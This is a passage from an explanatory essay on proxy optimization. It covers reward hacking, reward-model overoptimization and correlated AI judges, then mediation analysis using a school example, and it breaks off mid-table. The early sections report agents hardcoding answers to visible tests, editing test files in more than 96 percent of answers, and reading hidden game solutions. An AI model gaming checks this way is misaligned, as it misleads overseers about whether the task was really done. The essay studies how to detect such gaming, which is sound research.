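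They also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Nobody had optimized it against the visible tests in *SpecBench*, yet it passed 97.8 percent of those and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of its failures were on tests that require a compiler to reject invalid programs. The researchers still call this reward hacking, because the compiler's developers had relied on a different test suite that contains only valid programs. But the gap arose mainly because the hidden tests cover something that the visible ones do not. For agents that did optimize against the visible tests, the median gap on this task was 55 points, so the difference in content probably doesn't explain most of it. (The 14.5 points may be too low as a baseline, since half of the hidden tests came from the suite that the compiler's developers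 had used.)

The gap between a program's scores on visible and held-out tests roughly measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, whatever caused the gap, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent cheated.

### Separating bugs from hacks

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) says that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". It gives examples of the same model failing hidden tests with and without reward hacking. When asked to add up periods of time, the model wrote a general program that mishandles overlaps, a mistake the visible tests did not expose. When asked to sum some squares, it wrote a program that recognises the two visible inputs, returns the stored answers, and returns 0 for everything else. Both programs fail the hidden tests, so those tests alone cannot distinguish them.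 The researchers therefore had a language model read each program alongside the tests, and its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators.

They count hacks only among programs that pass the visible tests, because a program that fails them has neither solved the task nor exploited the proxy. Gabor and colleagues object to this kind of filter because it misses failed attempts to cheat. Those attempts matter to anyone studying how an agent behaves, but they don't help show whether a high score came through the goal, because a program that fails the visible tests has no high score to explain.

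The main experiment in *Countdown-Code* avoids the problem of honest bugs. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It can edit both the problem file and the test file. A separate program checks the expression against the original problem, and training never uses the result. The unedited test applies the same rules as this program, so only tampering can make an answer pass one and fail the other.

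With that exact measure, Khalifa and colleagues could follow hacking as it developed. When they trained eight models directly on the test result, only two learned to hack. They then trained models that had resisted hacking on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which happened to contain hacks. After further training on the test result, one of these models tampered in more than 96 percent of its final answers, and its true success rate had dropped. When they removed the hacks from the examples beforehand, hacking stayed near zero. Few real tasks have a check this easy and exact, and developers who had one could train on it.

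In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) build opportunities to cheat into text games such as Wordle. They add a file system, hide the solution or a flawed copy of the game's code in it, and automatically log any agent that uses either. The log does not depend on the agent's skill at the game, so it helps separate cheating from lack of skill. In three games with five levels of difficulty, most of the models they tested cheated more as the games got harder. Some of the growth in the *SpecBench* gap could therefore be real hacking on harder tasks. However, the log covers only the hacks the designers anticipated, and an agent that reads the hidden solution might have won without it.

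### Gold reward models

The use of a gold reward model goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, the experiments used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label which of two answers was better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

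The proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Simple formulas describe the gold score in terms of *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from those of the original model:

```
best-of-n sampling:       gold score = d·(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning:   gold score = d·(α − β·log d)
```

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Under best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. The researchers chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with *n* up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them for longer.

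The fall in the gold score rules out the benign case of Goodhart's law, in which the goal keeps improving. The paper attributes the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. A gap between the proxy and gold scores does not by itself rule out the benign case, because it opens well before the peak, while the goal is still improving.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the possible improvement depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified model, they prove that

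```
gain in gold score ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})
```

where σ is the spread of gold scores among answers, *K* is how far the optimizer may move the model (again as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. The optimizer can't do better than picking the best of those, and the best of *N* draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log *N*) above the average.

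Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and as many as 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape fitted the results with an *R*² between 97 and 99 percent. If the gain grows as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, going from 3,000 to 300,000 increases it by only about a quarter. The formula also implies that the gold score has a limit for any fixed set of comparisons, beyond which any further rise in the proxy must come from something other than the goal.

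The true reward does not always rise and then fall as a proxy is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks answers perfectly, so optimizing it does no harm. With other errors, the true reward may fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A single gold score at the end of training can't distinguish these cases, so evaluators need to measure the gold score throughout training.

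Two recent papers report models that got worse at the goal during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained to answer medical questions using rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers. Its score on a separate, harder medical benchmark peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 steps and then declined, while its training score rose to 72 percent. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger drop in a model for legal questions. Of 320 held-out questions with known answers, the model got 141 wrong after training that it had got right before, and only 4 right that it had got wrong before. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

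These falls are better evidence than a gap of the same size, because incomplete transfer alone can't explain them. The medical result is slightly weaker evidence, because a model can improve on the questions it trains on while getting worse at others.

### Ensembles and shared errors

In the gold-model experiments, the gold score is the goal by definition. Outside such experiments, a stronger reward model is still a proxy for what people want, and it is useful as a held-out measure only if its errors differ from those of the proxy being optimized. Combining several reward models into an ensemble likewise helps only if their errors differ.

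Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their random starting points. They optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, so that an answer could not get a high score by exploiting one faulty model. With best-of-*n* sampling, this practically eliminated the fall in the gold score. With reinforcement learning, it did so only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

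Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with preferences from human annotators. Ensembles helped, especially when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on a large body of text). On a summarization task, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the original model's 90 percent of the time, compared with about 85 percent for a single reward model. But several hacks remained. The share of assistant answers in list format rose to about 50 percent, from 8 percent in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Summaries optimized for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores did not prevent them.

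The experiment also included two held-out measures. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, and the other was a general-purpose language model that had never seen those data. Evaluation with the language model revealed more hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the proxy can overestimate how well optimization has worked.

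Reward models disagreed more as optimization went on, so disagreement is a useful warning sign. Agreement is harder to interpret because the models may share a bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models' errors cancel out on average, optimizing against a growing ensemble of them approaches the best achievable result, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√*n* for *n* reward models. If they share a bias, the optimized model approaches whatever that bias favours.

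Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*, then by a standard formula, averaging *n* of them is only as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are as good as about 1.8 independent judges, and no number of judges is better than 2 independent ones.

Using AI judges from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between language models from different providers as between models from the same provider, and that more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors. Mixing leading commercial models with openly downloadable ones gave the most independent information. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even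 between language models and a different kind of grading model. It lists several possible causes, including disagreement among the human raters whose labels were treated as correct. When those labels are doubtful, judges that agree with one another may appear to share a mistake they haven't made.

Shared errors also affect which systems score well, because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and underestimated stronger ones. The paper recommends checking each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers. Anyone using a judge as a held-out measure would need to repeat this check after optimization, because the optimized model may have learned to make the mistakes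 that the judge overlooks.

### When people review code that passed

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which agents try to fix real problems in open-source software. The agents see a description of the problem but not the tests, so a fix that passes has succeeded on a held-out measure. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) checked this measure against human judgement. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions.

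The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work in response to comments as a human contributor would, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what they can do. Maintainers probably care about many things that the tests don't check. This is a more likely explanation than hacking, because the agents had no visible tests to copy answers from. A hidden test built in the same way as visible ones will usually leave out the same things.

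Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a hidden test in the original benchmark that required a warning with one exact wording. The developers had settled on that wording in a discussion the agent could not see, so even an excellent fix would almost certainly fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes such problems to developers having written the tests to check one particular change, not every valid solution. Holding back such a test widens the gap between visible and hidden scores even for honest agents. Evaluators should therefore check that the task description contains everything a hidden test requires before counting a failure against the agent.

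## Splitting an effect into the part through the goal and the rest

The gap between the gains on two tests gives only a rough idea of how a rise in the proxy divides into on-path and off-path parts. Mediation analysis is meant to estimate each part directly, using three facts about each pupil: whether the pupil got the programme, how much the pupil knows, and the exam score. Psychologists and epidemiologists often use it. The estimates depend on assumptions that a randomized trial of the programme does not guarantee, including one that no experiment can guarantee.

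### Four effects of one programme

Let *L* be 1 if a pupil's school runs the programme and 0 if it doesn't. Let *G* be the pupil's knowledge and *P* their exam score. *G*(1) is what the pupil would know with the programme, and *G*(0) is what they would know without it. *P*(*l*, *g*) is the score the pupil would get with programme status *l* and knowledge *g*. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, because for each pupil we observe only the ones that match what actually happened.

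Suppose the average pupil knows 10 units without the programme and 12 with it, and the exam gives 30 points to everyone, 2 points per unit of knowledge, and 6 more to pupils who had the drilling. The average score is then 50 without the programme and 60 with it. The four standard effects, with E for the average over pupils, are:

```
total effect              E[P(1, G(1)) − P(0, G(0))] = 60 − 50 = 10
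controlled direct effect  E[P(1, g) − P(0, g)]       = 6, whatever g is
natural direct effect     E[P(1, G(0)) − P(0, G(0))] = 56 − 50 = 6
natural indirect effect   E[P(0, G(1)) − P(0, G(0))] = 54 − 50 = 4
```

The natural direct effect is the off-path effect, since it holds each pupil's knowledge at what it would have been without the programme. The natural indirect effect is the on-path effect, since it leaves out the drilling but sets each pupil's knowledge to what the programme would have produced.

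The controlled direct effect holds everyone's knowledge at one chosen level instead. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. An experimenter finds the controlled direct effect by giving every patient the same dose of aspirin and comparing those on the drug with those off it. The natural direct effect leaves each patient on the dose they would take without the drug. Some patients might take aspirin only when they are on the drug, and the drug might work for them only in combination with aspirin. For them the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not.

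In the school example the two direct effects are equal because drilling adds 6 points whatever a pupil knows. Suppose instead that it adds 6 points for a pupil with 10 units and 7 points for a pupil with 12. The total effect is now 11 points, but the natural direct effect is still 6 and the natural indirect effect is still 4. The remaining point comes from the extra knowledge and the drilling together. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, give the two usual ways to make the parts add up to the total. Here, one gives 6 direct and 5 indirect, and the other gives 7 direct and 4 indirect. A ministry that plans to stop the drilling and keep the teaching should use the second, because a gain of 4 points will remain.

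The shared part can be large. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) describes an invented training programme that raises an exam's pass rate from 24 to 70 percent and also raises the share of students who do a lot of homework from 40 to 75 percent. In the programme, 80 percent of students who do a lot of homework pass, compared with 40 percent of the others. Outside it, the figures are 30 and 20 percent.

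```
natural direct effect   = (40 − 20)·0.60 + (80 − 30)·0.40 = 32 points
natural indirect effect = (30 − 20)·(0.75 − 0.40)         = 3.5 points
```

The total is 46 points, so 10.5 points belong to neither effect. Extra homework alone explains 3.5 points of the rise, but it is also true that 14 points would disappear if the programme did not increase homework. Anyone who claims that "most of the gain went through the goal" therefore needs to define "went through the goal".

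### A score that nobody can observe

The natural direct effect depends on *P*(1, *G*(0)), the score a pupil would get if they had the programme but knew only what they would have known without it. This score averages 56 in the school example, but no pupil ever sits the exam in that state, because pupils in the programme have the knowledge it gave them. Nobody can tell how much each of them would otherwise have known.

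James Robins and Sander Greenland, who began the formal study of these effects in 1992, saw that this is a problem even for experimenters who can randomize both the lever and the mediator. Such an experiment measures the average score for every combination of programme and knowledge, but not the level of knowledge each pupil would have reached under the other condition. Andrews and Didelez (2020) explain in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that to learn this, researchers would have to observe a person under one condition, return everything to how it was before, and observe the same person under the other. This might be possible with a drug that leaves the body overnight, but pupils can't unlearn a year of mathematics.

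According to Pearl's 2014 account, researchers gave up on natural effects for nine years after this discovery. Interest returned when his 2001 paper gave conditions under which they can be estimated from ordinary data. These conditions replace the missing observations with assumptions about why pupils differ.

### The regression recipe

The usual method comes from the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny, whose 1986 article made it standard in the social sciences. If all the relationships are straight lines, two equations describe the school:

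```
G = i₁ + a·L + e₁
P = i₂ + d·L + b·G + e₂
```

Here *a* is the programme's effect on knowledge, *b* is the effect of one unit of knowledge on the exam score, and *d* is the off-path effect. (These are not the *a* and *b* of the audit formula.) The terms *e*₁ and *e*₂ cover everything else that makes pupils differ, and *i*₁ and *i*₂ are constants. The analyst fits the first equation to get *a* = 2, then the second to get *b* = 2 and *d* = 6. The on-path effect is *a*·*b* = 4.

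Alternatively, the analyst can regress scores on the programme alone, which gives the total effect of 10, and then subtract *d*. With ordinary least squares, both methods always give the same on-path estimate, even when it is badly wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is correct.

Baron and Kenny also told researchers to look for mediation only if the total effect differs from zero. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) shows that this step is unnecessary, because the effects through the two paths can cancel out. A school that replaces exam practice with good teaching might gain 4 points through knowledge and lose 4 because its pupils are less familiar with the exam. Its scores would not change, even though its pupils had learned something.

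If drilling helps well-taught pupils more, the second equation needs an extra term, *κ*·*L*·*G*. In the version where drilling adds 6 points at 10 units of knowledge and 7 at 12, *κ* is 0.5 and *d* is only 1. Here *d* is the effect of drilling on a pupil who knows nothing, so an analyst who reports it as the off-path effect will understate that effect considerably. The natural direct effect is *d* + *κ*·*G*(0), averaged over pupils, which is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. When the relationships aren't straight lines, the analyst can compare the outcomes at each level of the mediator and weight the differences by how common each level is, as Pearl did with the homework figures.

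### What the recipe assumes

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the four assumptions researchers usually make. *X* stands for the covariates (measured background facts about each pupil), and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

```
no confounding of lever and proxy   P(l, g) ⊥ L     among pupils with the same X
no confounding of goal and proxy    P(l, g) ⊥ G     among pupils with the same L and X
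no confounding of lever and goal    G(l) ⊥ L        among pupils with the same X
cross-world independence            P(l, g) ⊥ G(l′) among pupils with the same X
```

The data must also include pupils at each level of knowledge both with and without the programme, or there is nobody to compare.

Randomizing the programme satisfies the two assumptions about the lever. It doesn't guarantee the assumption about goal and proxy, which requires knowledge to be as good as randomly assigned among pupils with the same covariates and programme status. Schools don't assign knowledge at random, and pupils who know more tend to differ in motivation, family income and health, some of which affect exam scores other than through knowledge.

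Imai and colleagues combine the requirements into a condition called sequential ignorability, which treats first the lever and then the mediator (the goal) as if chance had assigned them. They prove that this condition is enough to estimate both natural effects, whether or not the relationships are linear. The condition also requires that the covariates that make the goal as good as random come from before the programme. Suppose the programme improves attendance, and pupils who attend regularly both learn more and feel calmer in the exam hall. Attendance then confounds the relationship between knowledge and scores, but adjusting for it in the usual way removes part of the programme's own effect. So measuring attendance isn't enough without further assumptions, such as that all the relationships are linear.

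Cross-world independence is harder to grasp because it connects two situations that never occur together. It requires the knowledge a pupil would have without the programme to be unrelated to the scores the pupil would get with the programme if their knowledge were fixed at any given level. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that no physical experiment can ensure this.

Andrews and Didelez give a medical example in which only this assumption fails. Knee replacement improves walking speed, and walking speed improves quality of life. They imagine a gene that slows people down by damaging their natural knees and also makes surgical scars heal badly. Because surgery replaces the natural knee with an artificial one, the gene affects walking speed only in people who haven't had surgery, and scarring only in people who have. It therefore causes no confounding within either group.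 Yet the people who would walk slowly without surgery are also the ones who would scar badly with it, and the recipe doesn't account for this connection.

To see how much this matters, they simulated hundreds of thousands of versions of the example. When quality of life was simply good or bad, the error in the direct effect was at most 0.04 on the probability scale in the settings they considered plausible. That is small in absolute terms but can be large relative to the effect. In one case, the true effect was −0.055 and the recipe gave −0.017. They also calculated that, without the cross-world assumption, the same data would allow direct effects from −0.42 to 0.57, so nearly all of the apparent precision came from the assumption.

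Robins and Greenland showed that an analyst does not need to assume cross-world independence if the lever's direct effect on each person is the same at every level of the mediator. The original school programme meets this condition, because drilling adds 6 points whatever a pupil knows. For such a programme, the main concern is the assumption about goal and proxy.

Other researchers prefer to ask a different question. Nabi and Benkeser describe interventional effects, which replace each person's own mediator value with a random draw from one group's values. These effects need no cross-world assumption, but they describe a policy that hardly anyone would carry out, and they don't necessarily show how the lever works. Separable effects suit the school better. They require the analyst to divide the lever into two components, such as teaching and drilling, so that one affects the proxy only through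 the goal and the other only by other routes. The analyst then asks what a programme with just one component would do, and a school could run that programme.

### A confounder can hide the drilling

Suppose some pupils get more support at home than others. Among pupils with the same programme status, home support accounts for half of the variation in knowledge. Each extra unit of support adds 1 unit of knowledge. It also adds 6 points to the exam score independently of knowledge, perhaps because well-supported pupils sleep and eat properly before the exam. Among pupils with the same programme status, one who knows one unit more than another has, on average, half a unit more support, which adds 3 points. An analyst who hasn't measured home support therefore finds that an extra unit of knowledge goes with 5 extra points instead of 2.

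Let *s* be the amount by which the confounder steepens the slope, here 3. If the school randomized the programme, the analyst still gets the right total effect and the right value of *a*. Only the slope is wrong, and the error carries over to the split:

```
estimated on-path effect  = a·(b + s)             = 2·5    = 10
estimated off-path effect = (d + a·b) − a·(b + s)
                          = d − a·s               = 6 − 2·3 = 0
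```

The regression misses the 6 points from drilling, so the programme appears to work entirely through knowledge. This happens because the regression compares pupils with equal knowledge but different support at home. In the programme, 12 units of knowledge is average, so pupils who know 12 units have average support. Without the programme, 12 units is well above average, and the pupils who reach it have, on average, one extra unit of support, worth 6 points on the exam. This matches the 6 points that pupils in the programme gain from drilling, so both groups score 60 and the regression estimates that the programme has no effect once knowledge is equal.

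A stronger confounder would make the off-path effect look negative. A confounder can also bias the estimate in the other direction. If schools give extra exam coaching to their weakest pupils regardless of the programme, the slope is too shallow, *s* is negative, and the off-path effect looks larger than it is. Under the formula, the error grows with *a*, so confounding can hide drilling only in a programme that also teaches something. A programme of pure drilling has *a* = 0, and the analyst estimates its off-path effect correctly however bad the confounding.

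Researchers often test for full mediation by adding the mediator to the regression and checking whether the treatment's coefficient falls to about zero. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) warns that this check is generally invalid when something unobserved affects both the mediator and the outcome, even in a randomized trial. Some newer tests for an effect that bypasses the goal don't assume that the goal is as good as randomly assigned.

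Adjusting for every available covariate can also create bias. Pearl's 2014 article gives cases in which one set of covariates removes the confounding between lever and mediator, another removes the confounding that affects the outcome, and using both sets together creates a new bias. The analyst has to decide what causes what before choosing covariates, and can't determine all of this from the data.

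### How large a confounder it would take

Analysts can rarely rule out confounding, so Imai and colleagues recommend calculating how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. They measure its strength by *ρ*, the correlation between *e*₁ and *e*₂ in the two equations. If no confounder links goal and proxy, *ρ* is zero. The analyst recalculates the mediated effect for other values of *ρ*.

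Imai and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, who in 1997 randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order report were about 0.54 points less tolerant of the Klan on a seven-point scale, though the estimate was imprecise. If *ρ* is zero, 0.51 points of this difference went through the students' views on how much public order matters. The mediated effect keeps its sign unless *ρ* is below −0.68. The most obvious confounder is political ideology, which would probably make *ρ* positive, since conservative students tend to care more about order and are sometimes more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. Imai and colleagues reasonably call the result fairly robust.

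However, the robust finding is only that *some* of the effect went through attitudes. Someone who wants to rely on a proxy usually needs to know that little of the effect went elsewhere, and that conclusion is much more sensitive to *ρ*. The total effect is the same whatever *ρ* is, so any change in the mediated part produces an equal and opposite change in the direct part. The experiment gives a direct effect of −0.03 at *ρ* = 0, but the estimate stays near zero only over a narrow range of *ρ*.

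The school's evaluator can do a simpler version with *s*. The true off-path effect equals the estimate plus *a*·*s*. If the estimate is zero and *a* is 2, a confounder that steepens the slope by 1 point per unit means 2 of the 10 points came from outside the goal. To find a plausible range for *s*, the evaluator could check how much scores vary with home support among pupils who know the same amount.

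That range has to come from outside the data. Imai and colleagues prove that in the linear model, if the lever is randomized but the mediator may be confounded, the data are consistent with any value of *ρ* between −1 and 1 and with any mediated effect. Their method also covers only confounders that precede the lever, so it would not help with the attendance example.

### A noisy measure creates an off-path effect

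So far the analyst has had an exact measure of each pupil's knowledge. In practice the analyst has only another test, and its random errors cause a different problem. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, notes that this kind of error has received much less attention than confounding, although educational tests measure ability only indirectly.

Let *r* be the reliability of the knowledge test among pupils with the same programme status, so that a share 1 − *r* of the variation in their results is chance. Random error doesn't bias *a*, because it averages out within each group. But it flattens the slope between measured knowledge and exam scores from *b* to *r*·*b*, since some of the pupils who appear to know more were just lucky on the day. The estimates become:

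```
estimated on-path effect  = r·a·b
estimated off-path effect = (d + a·b) − r·a·b = d + (1 − r)·a·b
```

Suppose a programme with no drilling teaches 5 units, worth 10 points on the exam. With a reliability of 0.6, the analyst will attribute 6 points to knowledge and 4 to something else, even though all 10 come from knowledge.

Suppose average knowledge is 10 units without the programme and 15 with it. Among pupils who measure 12, those without the programme probably had some good luck and really know 11.2 units on average, while those in the programme probably had some bad luck and really know 13.2. The regression treats the two groups as equally knowledgeable, so it counts the 4 points that come from the 2-unit difference as a direct effect of the programme.

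*Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data* derives the same result for genetic studies. Even when a gene affects an outcome entirely through one trait, the gene and outcome remain associated after adjusting for the measured trait, unless the trait is measured without random error. A larger sample doesn't remove this false off-path effect and only makes the analyst more certain of it.

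At a reliability of 0.45, the figure for states' two-year NAEP trends, more than half of a wholly on-path effect would look off-path. An analyst who knows the reliability can correct for it by dividing the estimated slope by *r*. In the example, 1.2 ÷ 0.6 gives the true slope of 2. This corrects only for random error. If the drilling also raises scores on the knowledge test, the analyst will still overestimate *a* and count some of the drilling's effect as learning.

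Noise and confounding can occur together. For the programme that teaches 2 units and adds 6 points by drilling, the results would be:

| Situation | Estimated slope | On-path estimate | Off-path estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measure, no confounder | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Confounder with *s* = 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Reliability of 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Confounder with *s* = 3, reliability of 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

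The analyst in the last row gets the right answer by luck. All four analysts would report the same total of 10 points, and none could tell from the regression output which row they were in. A modest off-path estimate is weak evidence of gaming when the goal measure is noisy, and an estimate near zero is weak evidence against gaming when pupils who know more also have other advantages in the exam.

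### Schooling and general ability

People who stay in school longer do better on intelligence tests. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) asked whether this is because schooling raises general ability. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, *g*. Here, schooling is the lever, *g* is the goal and the test scores are the proxy. The researchers had no separate measure of *g*, so they had to infer it from the same scores whose rise they wanted to explain.

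The data came from 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11 in a survey of Scottish schoolchildren. At about 70 they took ten tests of memory, reasoning, speed and other skills. Ritchie and colleagues fitted three models, all adjusting for the score at age 11. In Model A, schooling affects scores on the ten tests only through *g*. Model B adds direct effects on two of the tests, which measure memory for stories and speed at matching symbols to digits. In Model C, schooling doesn't affect *g* but directly affects scores on seven of the ten tests.

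They compared the models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a model for fitting the data badly and for having more adjustable parameters. Lower values are better. The table also shows two measures of each model's absolute fit, RMSEA and CFI. An RMSEA below about 0.06 and a CFI above 0.95 indicate a good fit.

| Model | What schooling affects | AIC | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
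| A | *g* only | 53,515.39 | 0.061 | 0.961 |
| B | *g* and two tests | 53,506.21 | 0.060 | 0.963 |
| C | seven tests, not *g* | 53,496.31 | 0.061 | 0.966 |

Model C beats Model A by 19.08 and Model B by 9.90, both clear differences by the usual standards. In absolute terms, though, all three models fit about equally well. A researcher who had tried only Model A would have found a good fit and a significant effect of schooling on *g*, and might well have reported that schooling works through general ability.

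Model C kept its advantage after some changes to the analysis, such as restoring three direct effects that the researchers had dropped. When they adjusted each of the ten tests separately for the score at age 11, Model C still beat Model A by 14.34, but its lead over Model B shrank to 1.77.

The results are good evidence against full mediation, but weaker evidence that schooling leaves *g* unchanged. If schooling raised scores only by raising *g*, it would raise each test score in proportion to how strongly that test depends on *g*, and the results don't fit that pattern. The ten tests give only ten effects of schooling to explain, while a model with an effect on *g* and a direct effect on every test has eleven unknowns. Any assumed effect on *g* will therefore fit equally well if the direct effects are adjusted to match. Model C avoids this problem by setting the effect on *g* to zero. In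 support of this assumption, three tests of short-term memory needed no direct effect of schooling, though all three depend on *g*. If schooling had raised *g*, something else would have had to lower the scores on those three tests by just enough to cancel the gain.

Nobody randomized these people to more or less schooling. Ambition or family circumstances could have affected both how long they stayed at school and which skills they kept up over the next half-century. The score at age 11 controls for some of this, but it came from a single test, and Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that it captures earlier ability only in part. The evidence for the total effect is stronger. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) reports a meta-analysis of reforms that made pupils stay at school longer, in which each extra year raised IQ by about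 2 points. Such reforms are much closer to a randomized trial, but we can't tell from them how the 2 points divide between *g* and particular skills. According to Lövdén and colleagues, studies that have tried to separate the two have generally found, as Ritchie's team did, that schooling acts on narrower skills.

They also raise the more basic objection that *g* may not cause anything. In the mutualism model, no general ability produces all the scores. Particular skills help one another develop. A child with a larger vocabulary learns to reason more easily, and a child who reasons well picks up new words faster. The skills end up correlated, and *g* summarizes the correlation. Schooling could then act only on particular skills, and a model in which schooling has no effect on *g* would fit best even if schooling made people better at nearly everything. *Network Models for Cognitive Development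 and Intelligence* notes that a century of research has produced no consensus on where *g* comes from, so the objection is hard to dismiss.

Mediation analysis can split an effect into the part through the goal and the rest only if the goal is a cause of the proxy. Borsboom and colleagues require the same of whatever a valid test measures. Many goals may not meet this condition. If "mathematical ability" is only a name for being good at fractions, algebra, geometry and so on, a programme that teaches fractions well will raise exam scores, but not through any such ability, and the analysis will count what the pupils learned as an off-path effect.

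## Testing for any effect that bypasses the goal

Mediation analysis can overlook 6 points of drilling because it has to treat pupils' knowledge as if chance had assigned it. Kwon and Roth (2026), in *Testing Mechanisms*, do without that assumption by asking a narrower question. They don't try to divide the lever's effect into natural direct and indirect effects. They test whether all of it ran through the goal, for everybody. With *P*(*l*, *g*) again standing for the score a pupil would get with programme status *l* and knowledge *g*, the hypothesis is:

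```
P(1, g) = P(0, g)   for every pupil and every level of knowledge g
```

They call this the sharp null of full mediation. It is "sharp" because it requires the off-path effect to be zero for every pupil, not just on average. If the off-path effect of drilling raised half the pupils' scores by 5 points and lowered the other half's by 5, the average would be zero but the hypothesis would be false.

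### The lever as an instrument

Economists who want to measure how knowledge affects exam scores can't randomize knowledge, so they look for an instrument, which is something that is randomly assigned, changes knowledge, and affects scores only by changing knowledge. A randomized programme meets the first two conditions if it changes anyone's knowledge. The third condition is full mediation, so evidence that the programme is an invalid instrument is evidence of an off-path effect. Economists already had tests for invalid instruments, which Kwon and Roth adapted.

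These tests usually also need the assumption of monotonicity, which here means that the programme never lowers anyone's knowledge. The teachers who neglected stronger pupils to help borderline ones would violate it.

Suppose the goal is binary, such as whether a pupil has learned long division, and the proxy is whether the pupil passes an exam on it. Under monotonicity there are only three types of pupil. Always-takers learn long division with or without the programme, never-takers don't learn it either way, and compliers learn it only with the programme.

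Now consider the pupils who pass without having learned long division. With the programme, all of them are never-takers, because the compliers have learned it. Without the programme, the group can include both never-takers and compliers. If full mediation holds, each never-taker gets the same result either way, so the programme can only shrink this group. The same argument applies to pupils who fail without having learned, or who get any other result. For pupils who have learned, it runs in reverse, because the programme adds compliers to the always-takers. Writing *L* for the lever, *G* for the goal and Pr for the share of pupils, full mediation therefore implies:

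```
Pr(P in A, G = 0 | L = 1)  ≤  Pr(P in A, G = 0 | L = 0)
Pr(P in A, G = 1 | L = 1)  ≥  Pr(P in A, G = 1 | L = 0)
for every set A of possible scores
```

An evaluator can check both lines by counting pupils. Neither requires knowing why some pupils learn more than others.

### A worked rejection

Suppose a randomized trial of the programme gives these results:

| | Without the programme | With the programme |
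|---|---|---|
| Has not learned, fails | 50% | 20% |
| Has not learned, passes | 20% | 30% |
| Has learned | 30% | 50% |

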